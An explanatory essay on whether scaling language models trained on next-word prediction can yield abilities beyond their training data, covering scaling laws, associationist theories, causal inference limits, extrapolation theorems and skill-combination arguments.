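# Whether scaling learned statistical associations can produce capabilities far beyond the training data

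## What counts as going beyond the training data

Large language models, which power ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini, are computer programs that take in text and estimate what comes next. Their abilities come from training, in which they predict enormous amounts of text that people wrote, and developers have scaled up this training year after year. Some researchers expect that a model that absorbs enough of the statistical regularities in human writing will come to do things that none of the writers could. Others expect little more than competent variations on what the writing already contained. The disagreement is hard to resolve partly because "beyond the training data" has several meanings, and people often cite a result about one of them in support of another.

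### Next-word training and scale

Text enters the model in pieces called tokens, each a short word or part of a longer one. *The Surprising Power of Next Word Prediction*, an explainer from CSET, a technology-policy centre at Georgetown University, illustrates training with the line "Mary had a little lamb". The model receives "Mary" and assigns a probability to every possible next token. The training program compares these probabilities with the word that actually follows, "had". An algorithm called backpropagation then works out how each adjustable number in the model, called a parameter or weight, contributed to the error, and the program shifts all of these numbers slightly to make "had" more probable after "Mary". The cycle then repeats with "Mary had". *Large Language Models explained briefly* (Sanderson and Sun, 2024) compares the parameters to dials on a very big machine, which start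 at random, when the output is gibberish, and which no person ever sets deliberately.

Loss measures the model's error. For a single token, it is the negative natural logarithm of the probability the model gave to the correct token, so a probability of 0.1 gives a loss of 2.3, a probability of 0.5 gives 0.69, and a probability of 1 gives 0. The first stage of training, called pretraining, lowers the average loss over the whole body of text and produces the base model. Developers then train the base model further, partly by reinforcement learning, which makes the model's own attempts more likely when they score well.

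"Scaling" means increasing three quantities together: the number of parameters, the amount of text, and the computation that training consumes. Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020), in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, trained models with between 768 and 1.5 billion parameters on between 22 million and 23 billion tokens, and found that the loss fell along a smooth curve. Where the number of parameters $N$ was the only bottleneck, the curve was

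$$L(N) = (N_c/N)^{\alpha_N}, \qquad \alpha_N \approx 0.076,$$

with $N_c$ a constant that depends on the vocabulary. Doubling the parameters multiplies the loss by about 0.95. The exponent for computation was smaller still, about 0.05, so ten times the computation takes roughly 11% off the loss. The textbook *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) adds a floor to the formula, a level of loss that no amount of scale removes, since some of what people write next is unpredictable.

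Developers have since scaled models far beyond the experiments by Kaplan and colleagues. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026), a technical report from the Chinese company DeepSeek, describes a model with 1.6 trillion parameters, 49 billion of them active at a time, trained on 33 trillion tokens of text. That is about a thousand times the parameters of the largest model in those experiments and about fourteen hundred times the text of the largest dataset. The *International AI Safety Report* (2025), an expert assessment for governments, estimated that leading models were growing about fourfold a year in computation and two and a half times a year in text. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) notes that recent gains have come increasingly from later training stages and from extra computation when models are used.

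The loss curve is a poor guide to this question because the loss is an average over all text. If one token in ten thousand is the answer to an arithmetic problem, and a model goes from giving each right answer a probability of 0.1 to giving it a probability of 1, its average loss drops by only 0.00023, even though it has mastered arithmetic.

### Why people speak of associations

An association here is a learned statistical link that makes one feature of the input or output more or less likely given another. This describes pretraining well, because each adjustment makes a token more probable after the tokens that preceded it. The training program checks nothing else, so it rewards a true rule or a general method only to the extent that it improves the prediction of the next token.

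The learned associations need not be between surface words, though. CSET recounts a 2017 project in which OpenAI trained a model only to predict product reviews, one character at a time. Part of the model became extremely good at telling favourable reviews from unfavourable ones, although nobody had trained it to do this. Presumably it learned to because a review's mood helps predict how the review continues. "Association" therefore describes what training rewards, but doesn't specify what procedure the trained weights carry out. That procedure can vary widely, as addition shows.

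### Three ways to add

There are a million sums of two whole numbers below 1,000, counting 2 + 3 and 3 + 2 separately. Suppose a learner's training data consist of 900,000 of these sums, and 347 + 286 is not among them.

The learner might store a table of the sums it has seen. The table is perfect on those 900,000 and useless on the rest.

The learner might instead pick up partial patterns. Final digits of 7 and 6 go with a total that ends in 3. Numbers close to 347 and 286 go with totals from 628 to 637, as nearby sums such as 345 + 284 suggest. Only 633 fits both patterns, so the learner gets a sum it has never seen right without any step that resembles adding. Each pattern is a heuristic, a rule of thumb that works for some class of inputs and fails outside it. If the size pattern is looser and leaves a range of thirty consecutive numbers, three of them end in 3 and the learner has to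 guess. This case is realistic, since *Arithmetic Without Algorithms* (2024) describes neurons in a language model that respond to the range or the digit pattern of a result.

The learner might instead acquire the carrying procedure. Seven and six make 13, so it writes 3 and carries 1. Four, eight and the carried 1 make 13, so it does the same. Three, two and the carried 1 make 6. This requires only 200 small facts (a hundred pairs of digits, each with or without a carry) and a rule for moving to the next column.

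| What the learner has | 347 + 286, missing from the data | Two twenty-digit numbers |
|---|---|---|
| Table of sums already seen | No answer | No answer |
| Patterns for last digit and rough size | Right if the size pattern is tight enough | Last digit right, the rest a guess |
| Carrying procedure | Right | Right, if no step slips |

A test on three-digit sums may not distinguish the last two rows, but the long sum does. A complete table for twenty-digit numbers would also need $10^{40}$ entries, while carrying still needs only its 200 facts. *Computational Complexity as an Intuition Pump for LLM Generality*, an essay on the wider debate, makes the general point that memorization requires capacity that grows with the variety of tasks, whereas an adaptive algorithm can use a constant amount and take more time instead. The 200 facts are themselves associations between digits, so a learner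 made entirely of associations could still carry.

### Four meanings of "beyond"

The most modest meaning is *unseen examples of a familiar kind*. The sum 347 + 286 is new, but the system has seen thousands like it. Such a sum falls inside the training distribution, which is the range of examples a system was trained on and the frequency of each kind. Answering it is called interpolation, and language models clearly do this. Kaplan and colleagues kept 660 million tokens out of training and measured the loss on text of that sort. They also tested models on books and Wikipedia, which differed from the training text. The loss there was higher by a roughly constant amount, but it improved in step with the loss on the held-out text. This shows transfer, but only from one body of ordinary human prose to another.

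*New combinations of familiar parts* require more of a learner. One that has seen sums in ordinary digits, and separately how to read and write Roman numerals, may never have seen XLVII + XXIX. It has to join the two skills to answer LXXVI, which researchers call compositional generalization. Adding twenty-digit numbers is a related case, since every column is familiar and only the number of columns is new. It is also extrapolation, because the answer lies outside the region that the examples cover. Success on unseen three-digit sums is not evidence of either ability, because partial patterns in the examples are enough to produce it.

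Another sense of going beyond the data is *performing better than the people who produced it*. If the sums come from pupils who each get one in ten wrong, in scattered ways, a model that matches the data well gives each correct total a probability of about 0.9 and spreads the rest over many errors. Always taking the model's most probable answer then gives a nearly perfect score, higher than any pupil's. The method is still the pupils' own, though, and if they had all forgotten to carry, the model would have reproduced the mistake. Skill at combining parts doesn't guarantee better performance either, since a system can combine familiar steps in new ways and still do each of them worse than the people it learned from.

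In the most demanding sense, going beyond the training data means introducing *new concepts or methods*. A learner that had seen only whole numbers and sums would qualify if it introduced negative numbers so that 3 − 5 would have an answer. Outperforming the people who produced the data does not establish this, as the example of the pupils shows. Even a spectacular result can leave it unclear whether anything new was introduced. The Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) certifies a computer-checked proof of a famous conjecture about prime numbers. A mathematician found the proof with the model Claude. But Business Standard's *Riemann puzzle* reports that a conventional readable explanation is still missing, and without one it is hard to tell what in the argument is new.

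People disagree about where combination ends and invention begins. A commenter on the essay about computational complexity argues that people produce genuinely new concepts perhaps a few times in a lifetime, and that even these are almost always recombinations of old ones. If so, the difference is one of degree. It still matters in practice, because finding a method that a whole field had missed is much rarer than joining two textbook skills. Lists of what AI can do sometimes blur the two. The 2026 safety report, which drew on evidence from before December 2025, put problems that need "novel insight" and those that need "heavy compositional reasoning" into a single entry among the things that AI could not yet do, although a system might be able to solve one kind and not the other.

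### Reasoning, open-endedness and two kinds of progress

Mechanistic reasoning means deriving an answer from a model of how the parts of a thing act on each other, or from rules that hold however rare the case is, such as carrying in addition. For example, if the first of seven meshed gears in a row turns clockwise, so does the seventh, because neighbours turn in opposite directions. If the row is bent into a ring so that the seventh gear also meshes with the first, no gear can turn, because two neighbours would have to turn the same way. Someone who relies on remembering that "odd gears turn clockwise" gets the ring wrong, but working through the contacts between the gears gives the right answer even to someone who has never seen such a ring. Knowing the training method is not enough to tell whether next-word training can produce weights that reason this way, or how often it does, so the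 finished model has to be examined.

Open-ended capability keeps extending to new kinds of problem, partly by building on the system's own earlier results. Carrying is fully general for addition, since it works on numbers of any length, but it is not open-ended because it does not lead to multiplication. A learner that noticed repeated addition, developed multiplication from it, and then used multiplication to work out areas would show a small degree of open-endedness. Open-endedness also differs from breadth, because a system could handle thousands of kinds of task that its training data covered without being able to extend to new ones.

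Two further terms, impressive and functional, describe progress by its results in the world. Progress is impressive when AI produces results that leading experts had tried and failed to reach, and functional when AI does known kinds of useful work more cheaply or dependably. A system could show either without the other. It might solve an old mathematical problem but be bad at processing invoices, or process invoices at a tenth of the present cost without ever producing a result that surprised an expert. The 2026 safety report calls current capabilities "jagged" because systems succeed on difficult benchmarks but fail at some basic tasks, so neither case is far-fetched.

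Functional progress without new ideas could still be very large. The same commenter thinks that recipes people have learned from others cover the vast majority of important tasks, and that a system that solved 99% of problems might make work nearly a hundred times faster. That would be true only if the remaining 1% took just 1% of the time. If novel problems take up half of a researcher's week, solving everything else instantly would at most double the pace.

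### The two opposed answers

The essay on computational complexity calls the two camps the Scaler and the Skeptic, and acknowledges that both descriptions are loose. It associates the Scaler with the large AI companies and the Skeptic with researchers such as François Chollet, Gary Marcus and Melanie Mitchell.

The Scaler argues that scale, with suitable software around the model, turns learned associations into general ability. On this view, better prediction eventually requires learning procedures and models of the world, which also apply to problems not in the data, and the resulting systems help build their successors.

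The Skeptic argues that associations remain tied to the data that produced them. According to a textbook chapter from Manning, GPT models do best on tasks that resemble common ones in their training data and fail when a task is sufficiently novel. The strong form of this view is that the models only memorize. A weaker form is that they also learn some general methods, and no particular task is out of reach in principle, but they rely on memorization so heavily that reaching general ability this way would cost more than anyone can pay.

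## Arguments from the nature of association

Philosophers debated how much a mind can do by association long before computers existed. In the 1730s David Hume proposed that one thought leads to another because experience has linked them. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Associationist Theories of Thought*, he held that two ideas become linked when the experiences they come from resemble each other, occur close together, or are cause and effect, and that every idea originates in experience. Ivan Pavlov demonstrated association in the laboratory with dogs that came to salivate at a bell because it had regularly accompanied food. Edward Thorndike showed that animals also learn from consequences, using cats that learned to lift a lever because lifting it opened the box that held them. B. F. Skinner later extended this kind of learning to human behaviour in general, including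 language.

The simplest version of the theory, in which a link grows stronger whenever two things occur together, failed in the laboratory. Leon Kamin taught rats that a light predicts a shock, and then began sounding a tone along with the light. The tone now accompanied every shock, yet the rats learned nothing about it. Robert Rescorla and Allan Wagner explained the result in 1972 with a rule in which error drives learning:

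$$\Delta V_i = \alpha_i\beta\,\Big(\lambda - \sum_j V_j\Big)$$

Here $V_i$ is the strength of the link between cue $i$ and the shock, $\lambda$ is the greatest strength the shock can support, the sum covers all the cues present, and $\alpha_i$ and $\beta$ set the speed of learning. Once the light alone has reached $\lambda$, the term in brackets is zero and the tone's link to the shock gains no strength. Language model training belongs to the same family because it also corrects prediction errors rather than simply counting how often things occur together.

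By the 1980s most psychologists had moved to theories in which the mind works like a computer program, applying rules to symbols. Connectionists revived the older idea that the mind works by association. They built networks of simple units joined by weighted links and adjusted the weights until the network gave the right outputs. Today's language models descend from those networks. Several arguments about what such systems can do, based on what an association is, also grew out of that work.

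### Frequency and the structure of thought

In 1988 Fodor and Pylyshyn, in *Connectionism and Cognitive Architecture*, argued that the new networks had inherited the central weakness of the old theory. Their argument comes down to this:

- An associative learner's links depend on how often things have gone together in its experience.
- The abilities of a thinker come in families that share a structure, whatever the frequencies. Nobody understands "John loves the girl" without also being able to understand "the girl loves John".
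- Links that depend on frequency do nothing to ensure that abilities come in such families.
- So a mind must be more than an associative network.

Fodor and Pylyshyn called this property of thought systematicity, and explained it by comparison with a phrase book. Someone who learns English from a phrase book may know how to say that Granny's cat is on Uncle Arthur's mat but not that Uncle Arthur's cat is on Granny's mat. Nobody who speaks English is in that position. Reasoning is systematic in the same way, but a network might infer "John went to the store" from a sentence about two people going to the store, and from a sentence about four, but not from a sentence about three. Fodor and Pylyshyn considered the reply that a designer could choose to build systematic networks, and answered that a theory of the mind has to explain why such gaps never occur. They also considered it cheating that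 Hume had supplemented association with an "imagination" that could take ideas apart and recombine them, so that a horse and a horn make a unicorn.

The claim that frequency-based links cannot ensure systematicity is the weak point, because it assumes that associations join items with no internal parts. In the networks that Fodor and Pylyshyn described, one unit stands for the whole thought that John loves the girl and another for the thought that the girl loves John, and the two units have nothing in common. Chater and Oaksford (1990), in *Autonomy, implementation and cognitive architecture*, objected that connectionists had already made many attempts to give networks structured representations. *On being systematically connectionist* (1994) lists half a dozen models offered as answers to Fodor and Pylyshyn's challenge, but comments that it was generally unclear whether they answered it.

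The original argument's description does not fit present-day language models. A model receives "John loves the girl" and "the girl loves John" as the same tokens in a different order, and it applies the same weights at every position, so what it learns about "girl" as the one who is loved is at least available when the girl does the loving. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy also cites a 2023 study by Lake and Baroni in which networks trained on many related tasks learned to interpret new combinations of familiar elements much as people do.

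*Connectionism and the language of thought* (1994) describes Fodor and Pylyshyn's fallback argument as a dilemma. If a network's representations lack structure, the network is mere association and too weak to explain much of thought. If they have structure, the network only implements a symbol-processing system and so adds nothing to psychology. The second possibility may trouble a psychologist who wants connectionism to be a new theory of the mind, but it is no reason to doubt what a trained system can do, because a network that implements a symbol-processing system has all of that system's abilities.

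The remaining argument is that training does not guarantee that a network will generalize to every combination. A program written to handle "X loves Y" handles every X and Y by construction, but a trained network does so only if training happened to produce weights that do. Training may instead produce weights that handle most cases but not all, and the failures should then be concentrated in arrangements that are rare in the data.

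### Seeing and doing

A learner can learn only what its data determine, even if its thoughts are perfectly structured. The computer scientist Judea Pearl has argued that data on which things occur together leave out most of what people want to know about causes. In *The Book of Why* (2018), written with Dana Mackenzie, he arranges questions on a ladder with three rungs. The lowest rung, association, covers what one observation suggests about another. The second, intervention, covers what would happen if someone acted. The highest, counterfactuals, covers what would have happened in a particular case if something had been different.

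Suppose that a barometer reads low on 200 days out of 1,000. Storms follow on 140 of those days and on 40 of the other 800. The chance of a storm given a low reading is then 140/200, or 0.7. Now someone jams the needle so that it points to "low" every day. If low air pressure causes both the reading and the storms, jamming the needle does nothing to the weather, and storms still come on 180 days in 1,000. If the reading itself somehow caused the storms, they would come on 700. Pearl marks the difference with an operator called "do". On the air-pressure account,

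$$P(\text{storm} \mid \text{low reading}) = 0.7, \qquad P(\text{storm} \mid do(\text{low reading})) = 0.18,$$

while on the other account both values are 0.7. The log of readings and storms is identical in the two cases, so no analysis of the log alone, however clever, can choose between them. Recording the air pressure as well would not finish the job. A log in which pressure accounts for the whole link between needle and storm is what one would see if pressure moved the needle, but also if the needle moved the pressure and the pressure then made the storms. People reject the second story because they know how barometers work, and that knowledge isn't in the log.

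Pearl's point about the weather log applies to language models only if they train solely on bottom-rung data, meaning passive observations. If they do, a model cannot know what an action would do, except by luck. The point itself is mathematical, and I know of no serious dispute about it, but the premise about training data is doubtful because text, unlike a weather log, contains more than passive observations.

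Clinical trials, recipes, repair manuals and software bug reports describe people changing one thing and recording what happened. Text also states causal facts directly, such as that a barometer measures air pressure but does not affect it. Although the model only predicts tokens and has never intervened in anything, Pearl's limit concerns the information in the data, and records of interventions contain more causal information than passive observations such as weather records.

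Andrew Lampinen and colleagues took this reply further in *Passive learning of active causal strategies in agents and language models* (2023). They trained agents purely by imitation, on recordings of an expert who experimented to find out which variables affected which, then used the findings to reach a goal. At test time the agents could intervene, and they discovered and used causal links that never appeared in the training data. Language models also generalized such strategies when prompted with a few examples of experimentation and explanations of the reasoning. In both cases the learner had acquired a method for finding causes that it could apply to new ones.

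These were small, artificial settings, and the result depends on the learner being able to act after training. A model that can only read is still limited by what people have tried and reported. If asked about an untested drug, it can only infer the effect from known chemistry until someone runs a trial. A human expert who has only read the literature is in the same position, so the limit described by the ladder comes from the data and applies to any learner, not just associative ones.

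### A store of programs

François Chollet, one of the sceptics that the essay on computational complexity names, puts the problem in what a model does after training. His textbook *Deep Learning with Python* calls a language model an "interpolative database". In learning to predict text, the model has stored facts and also millions of small text-processing programs, and a prompt works as an address that points to some of them. If a user asks how to sort a list in Python and wants the answer in the style of a pirate, the model fetches the facts about sorting and then fetches and runs a program for pirate style. Asking for a buccaneer instead leads to a nearby address and a slightly different answer. The argument built on this picture runs as follows:

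- Training fixes the weights, so a model in use can only fetch what it has stored or blend stored items that lie close together.
- A sufficiently new problem requires a program that is neither stored nor a blend of stored ones.
- So a sufficiently new problem defeats the model, however easy a person finds it.

Chollet's best-known example is that, for some months after its release, ChatGPT answered that ten kilos of steel weigh the same as one kilo of feathers, because the web is full of the trick question with one kilo of each. He also reports that language models that cannot run code add numbers with only about 70% accuracy, and do better when the digits are common ones. He doesn't specify the models or sums in the book, so the figure is of little use as a measurement. The dependence on common digits would be more informative, since Fodor and Pylyshyn's argument gives reason to expect that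 kind of unevenness.

The pirate example, however, seems to conflict with the conclusion. The model has to apply one stored program to the output of another, and that particular pairing need not have occurred in the training data. Yet Chollet claims in the same chapter that language models are entirely incapable of combining functions this way. He also believes that everything new in the world is a recombination of a fairly small number of "atoms of meaning". If he is right, a system that had stored the atoms and could recombine them would be able to handle a great deal that is new. The disagreement is therefore about whether fixed weights rule out recombination.

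A language model can work in steps because each token it writes becomes part of its next input. The same fixed weights can then run repeatedly on the model's own intermediate results, as column-by-column addition requires. Chollet accepts much of this. He credits methods that search through reasoning steps, or adjust the weights while working on a problem, with the first "signs of genuine fluid intelligence". He saw these signs in late 2024, when OpenAI's o3 model took his own test, ARC-AGI. The ARC-AGI scores in the book are now out of date. He also grants that a smooth curve can represent a discrete program to some extent, much as a polynomial with enough coefficients can pass through any set of points, though he thinks this is a poor way to do it. His argument is now mainly about base models that answer in a single pass.

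Chollet also distinguishes skill at a task from how efficiently a system acquires skills. He defines intelligence as the range of new situations a system can handle relative to the information it started from, counting both built-in knowledge and experience. Skill alone proves little, because with nearly unlimited examples, even a program that looks up the most similar past case could play video games better than any person. A network would need thousands or millions of trial launches to learn how to land a rocket on the Moon, whereas people worked out the physics and needed very few.

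This is a reasonable definition, but it measures how efficiently a system learns and sets no limit on what the system can eventually do. A very inefficient learner could still outperform every human expert with enough data and computation. Efficiency becomes decisive where examples are scarce and nobody can get more, as in much original research. Efficiency can also vary widely among systems that learn by association. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a system from 2015 that needed the equivalent of 38 days of play to learn each Atari video game to a human level, and later systems that reached that level on many of the games in under two hours. The later systems needed more than 450 times less play on those games, though all of these systems learn by adjusting weighted links.

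### When a rule costs less than a list

Gwern Branwen, an independent writer, drew a much more hopeful conclusion from the same training process. His essay *The Scaling Hypothesis* (2020), a response to OpenAI's GPT-3, argues that large models learn general abilities because these become the easiest way to predict varied data. Training keeps reducing the model's prediction error, and memorization is enough for this while the data are few and similar. Once the data are varied enough, a general rule takes less information to encode than the memorized cases, so the model has to learn the rule to keep improving. If the data describe the world, some of these rules will be about the world.

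The sums from the previous section show how the costs compare. The total of two numbers below 1,000 lies between 0 and 1,998, so storing one total takes about 11 bits, a bit being the information in one yes-or-no choice. A table of 900,000 sums therefore takes about 9.9 million bits. Each of the 200 facts in the carrying procedure has one of 20 outcomes, a digit with or without a carry, and takes 4.3 bits, which makes roughly 860 bits in all. Suppose that the machinery for moving from column to column takes another 10,000. In general, if a rule costs $R$ bits and each memorized case costs $b$, the rule is cheaper once the number of cases $n$ satisfies

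$$n > R/b.$$

Here that happens at about a thousand sums, and by 900,000 the table costs about 900 times as much as the rule.

The arithmetic is sound, but the argument also assumes that training will find the more compact solution, which sceptics doubt. A loose collection of heuristics can greatly reduce the error early in training, after which the full procedure may offer little further gain. Chollet claims that a model trained on hundreds of thousands of sums reaches very high accuracy but never quite learns the exact procedure. Experiments are needed to test whether this is generally true, because the idea of association is compatible with either answer.

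The inequality also favours memorization when cases are rare. If a kind of problem appears only a hundred times in the data, storing the answers takes 1,100 bits, while storing the rule takes nearly 11,000. Read this way, the scaling hypothesis predicts that a model will learn general rules for common subjects and memorize fragments of obscure ones. This would explain both the successes that supporters cite and the failures that sceptics cite. More data would make some obscure subjects common enough for a model to learn their rules, but it would not do this for a method that nobody has ever used, because that method would be absent from the data at any scale.

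Learning to predict text could still take a model beyond what the writers knew, because accurate prediction can require more knowledge than writing the text did. Someone can type out a table of measured melting points without understanding why the values are what they are, but a model that accurately predicted unseen entries would need a good deal of chemistry, perhaps more than any chemist has. In practice, such tables are a tiny share of all text, so learning the chemistry would reduce the training loss very little.

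Supporters of scaling can also point out that an association may link an abstract feature to a method. Mathematicians often try induction when they meet a claim about every whole number, proving it for the first number and then showing that each case implies the next. A model could learn the link between "claim about every whole number" and "try induction" from thousands of proofs, and the link would also apply to a claim that nobody has written down before. The strength of the link would still depend on how often it appeared in the training data, but the model would need to be familiar only with the feature and the method, not with the particular claim.

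According to the encyclopedia, the philosopher Nicholas Shea calls a computation content-specific if it works only because of the particular things it represents. For example, a network that has learned which edges and textures go with "dog" has learned nothing about cats. Rules of logic, by contrast, work the same way whatever the subject. Shea argues that some systems trained by reinforcement learning already perform computations of this second kind, because they compare a new situation with every stored one by the same procedure, regardless of what the situations contain. Comparing things for similarity is still some way from logical inference, according to the encyclopedia, because logical inference depends on the structure of a thought.

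A model that has learned to associate problems with methods can apply those methods to new problems, but the methods still come from its training data. To go further, it would have to chain methods together. Fifty methods in sequences of five give $50^5$, or about 312 million, possible chains, far more than people have tried on most problems. Nearly all of these would be useless, so the benefit depends on how well the model can recognize the promising ones.

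### Mechanisms made of associations

"Association" and "mechanism" may describe the same system at two levels, as "moving electrons" and "sorting a list" both describe a working computer. Much of this dispute rests on the assumption that a system has only one or the other. One test of the two-level view is a small network that adds binary numbers, which use only the digits 0 and 1.

In each column, the network receives a digit $a$, a digit $b$ and a carry $c$ from the column before. It has two units, each of which switches on when its weighted inputs reach a threshold:

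$$\text{carry} = 1 \ \text{ if } \ a+b+c \ge 2, \qquad \text{digit} = 1 \ \text{ if } \ a+b+c-2\times\text{carry} \ge 1.$$

If all three inputs are 1, the carry unit switches on, and the digit unit receives 3 − 2 = 1 and also switches on, giving 11, which is three in binary. If two inputs are 1, the carry unit switches on and the digit unit receives 0 and stays off, giving 10, or two. The remaining cases also give the correct sum. Twenty such pairs in a row add any two twenty-digit binary numbers.

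Every link in this network is an association, except that a person chose the weights. Together, the links carry digits exactly, no matter how common the sum is. A mechanism can therefore consist of associations, so "it only has associations" doesn't imply "it has no mechanism". Fodor and Pylyshyn agreed that a network can implement a symbol-processing system. They denied only that the network would then be the right level at which to explain thinking.

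The example does not show that any particular trained model contains such a mechanism. The partial patterns for sums are also associations, so the word "association" does not settle the matter. A better test is whether accuracy falls on rarer cases that follow the same rule. Researchers can also look inside the model for the procedure.

In a stricter sense of "association", language models in use are not associative at all. John Locke observed in the seventeenth century that reasoning cannot break an association. The encyclopedia's example is someone who falls ill after eating lutefisk, a Scandinavian fish dish. The smell will keep making them feel sick even if they learn that poison was to blame and not the fish. Only new experience weakens the link. A language model, by contrast, can change its answers as soon as the prompt gives it new information, without any change to its weights. Even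 if the new prompt merely points to a different stored program, as Chollet would say, the stored programs respond to information in a way that Locke's associations do not.

In *The New Associationism*, an unpublished philosophy paper on what AI might teach us about human learning, Rothschild (2026) argues that associationism has been vindicated as an account of the learning mechanism. Language models learn to predict the next token, image generators learn to predict the noise added to a picture, and game-playing systems learn to predict how promising a position is. All of them learn by gradually correcting their errors, much as Rescorla and Wagner described in animals. This refutes the old argument that such learning is too weak in principle to support anything beyond pattern recognition.

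Rothschild does not extend the verdict to the architecture, the fixed design within which learning happens. Designers of image-recognition networks make them treat every small patch of a picture the same way. An image generator removes noise in a repeated loop, although its training covered only single steps. Language models rely on a component called attention, which lets the processing of each token draw on earlier ones. Classical associationists had nothing comparable. Rothschild also does not think that the trained system works by association: "What associationist training produces, however, is not itself associationist."

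Rothschild argues from what AI systems already do to what their learning mechanism must be capable of. This is a good way to refute a claim of impossibility, but it does not show how far the abilities extend. The paper also includes a difficult case for the view that good prediction leads to new concepts. According to Rothschild, general-purpose networks that learn from observations of physical systems do not recover Newton's laws unless researchers add purpose-built scaffolding. A network can predict a planet's next position very well from patterns in its earlier positions, and training it to reduce prediction error does not specifically favor representing forces.

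## What mathematical theory allows and rules out

A network that predicts a planet's next position from its earlier ones may make large errors when the planet enters a region its training examples didn't cover. Theorems describe in some detail how simple networks behave in such regions. Other theorems cover new combinations of familiar skills, long chains of steps, and the knowledge that a sufficiently general agent must have. All of these theorems rest on assumptions that deployed systems only partly meet.

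### Outside the range of the data

Many networks use rectified linear units, or ReLUs, which leave a positive input unchanged and turn a negative one into zero. The graph of such a network's output consists of straight pieces. Training can fit many short pieces closely to a curve where there are examples, but nothing in training makes the line bend beyond the last example.

Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2020), in *How Neural Networks Extrapolate*, proved this for networks with two layers. Along any direction $v$ away from the origin, the output $f$ approaches a straight line:

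$$f((t+h)v) - f(tv) \to \beta_v h \quad \text{as } t \to \infty,$$

where the slope $\beta_v$ depends on the direction and the training data. The proof assumes an infinitely wide network that learns in infinitely small steps. But Xu and colleagues also trained ordinary networks of various depths and widths, and straight lines fitted their outputs almost perfectly just outside the training range.

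Suppose such a network learns $y = x^2$ from examples with $x$ between −1 and 1. At $x = 1$ the curve has height 1 and slope 2. If the network continues at that slope, its output at $x = 10$ is 1 + 2 × 9 = 19, while the right answer is 100. At $x = 100$ the output is 199 instead of 10,000. The exact slope depends on the training run, but the error of any straight line grows without limit as $x$ increases.

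Working with digits avoids this failure. A learner that knows the hundred products of single digits, and the rules for shifting and carrying, can square a number of any size. For example, the training range includes 0.47, whose square is 0.2209. Squaring 47 gives 2209 and uses the same four products: 7 × 7, 7 × 4, 4 × 7 and 4 × 4. The number 10 is much larger than the training examples, but squaring it takes only products of 1 and 0, so every step is familiar. Numbers with more digits are still harder to square because they take more steps.

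Xu and colleagues found something similar in networks trained to find the shortest route through a web of connections. A standard algorithm repeatedly adds the length of the next connection to the distance so far and keeps the smallest total. A network with the "keep the smallest" operation built in only has to learn addition, which is linear, and it performed better on unfamiliar webs than a network that summed the totals instead. However, the designers had to know which non-linear operation the task needed. Xu and colleagues suggest that pretraining on broad data might supply such operations without a designer.

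A network is guaranteed to learn even a linear rule everywhere only if its training examples extend in every direction from the origin. A photo collection in which camels appear only in deserts fails the analogous condition because it lacks some combinations of features.

The theorem doesn't imply that a language model will answer 19, because language models have finite width and many layers, contain attention as well as simple units, and receive "10" as a token rather than a magnitude. But it still gives a reason not to treat a close fit to the examples, however many there are, as evidence that a network has found the rule behind them.

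### Why "interpolation" settles little

People who say that neural networks only interpolate often picture something like the $x^2$ curve. With a single feature, a new example lies between the known ones if its value is neither the largest nor the smallest. With more features, the usual definition uses the convex hull, the region inside a tight wrapping around all the known examples. A new example lies outside the hull if some weighted sum of its features is higher than the same sum for every known example. With hundreds of features, there are so many possible sums that nearly every new example exceeds all the known ones on at least one.

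Balestriero, Pesenti and LeCun (2021), in *Learning in High Dimension Always Amounts to Extrapolation*, cite a theorem about the convex hull of a set of points, which is the smallest convex region containing them. If points are spread evenly through a ball in $d$ dimensions and $d$ is large, a new point almost certainly falls outside the hull of $N$ others unless $N$ exceeds about $2^{d/2}/d$. That threshold is about 11 trillion points for 100 dimensions and $6 \times 10^{27}$ for 200. Real data are not spread evenly, so Balestriero and his colleagues also tested whether new photographs fell inside the hull of a million training photographs, using features computed by a trained image network. On 10 features chosen at random from the network's 512, 90% of the new photographs did. On 20 features 26% did, and on 30 only 1%.

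Image networks classify new photographs well even when the photographs lie outside the convex hull of the training data, so being outside the hull does not by itself make a network fail. Bonnasse-Gahot (2022), in *Interpolation, extrapolation, and local generalization in common neural networks*, argued that trained networks compress their inputs into a space with far fewer dimensions, where most test examples do lie inside the hull. But even in that space, being inside the hull did not seem to be what mattered for generalization.

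The same input can therefore count as extrapolation or interpolation depending on how it is described, and neither label predicts whether the model will get it right. The network in the $x^2$ example fails at 10 because the curve keeps bending and the network's output does not. Success depends on how the learned function compares with the true one at the new point, which is not determined by the position of the training examples alone.

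### More combinations than passages

For language, it is often more useful to ask whether the parts of a problem have occurred together before. Arora and Goyal (2023), in *A Theory for Emergence of Complex Skills in Language Models*, argue that the ability to combine skills follows from the scaling laws. In their theory, language consists of passages that each take several skills to understand. One of their examples is a classic test sentence: "The city councilmen refused the demonstrators a permit because they feared violence." A reader has to work out who "they" are, follow the "because", and know something about councils and demonstrations. A multiple-choice question, such as who feared violence, tests whether a model has understood the sentence.

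The theory assumes that each passage's skills are drawn at random from a long list. Because of this randomness, few skills can have much more than their share of a model's mistakes if the model makes mistakes on only a small share of passages and each passage combines several skills. Arora and Goyal use random graph theory to calculate how many skills can exceed their share by a given amount.

The theory extends competence at single skills to combinations of skills. Suppose a model makes mistakes on 10% of passages, and this counts as reasonable competence at single skills. Scaling up the model and its data tenfold roughly halves the part of the loss above the floor, and the theory assumes that mistakes fall with it, to 5% of passages. If the passages are then joined at random in pairs, at most 10% of the pairs contain a mistake, and each pair of passages exercises random pairs of skills.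 The argument for competence at single skills therefore applies equally to pairs. Another tenfold increase extends the result to combinations of four skills, and a third extends it to combinations of eight.

Nearly all of these combinations would be new to the model. With 1,000 skills, the number of ways to choose five is

$$\binom{1000}{5} = \frac{1000 \times 999 \times 998 \times 997 \times 996}{5 \times 4 \times 3 \times 2 \times 1} \approx 8.3 \times 10^{12},$$

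or 8.3 trillion. If the training data held 100 billion passages that each showed five skills, and no two showed the same five, they would still cover only about 1.2% of the combinations. A model that handled even a tenth of all combinations would have to be handling many that it had never met.

This count depends heavily on how many skills each passage shows. A passage with ten skills contains 252 different sets of five, so 100 billion such passages would contain about 25 trillion sets, three times as many as exist. Some sets would still be missing because others repeat, but counting alone could no longer show this. A claim that a model has combined skills in a new way therefore needs an estimate of how often those skills occur together in the training data.

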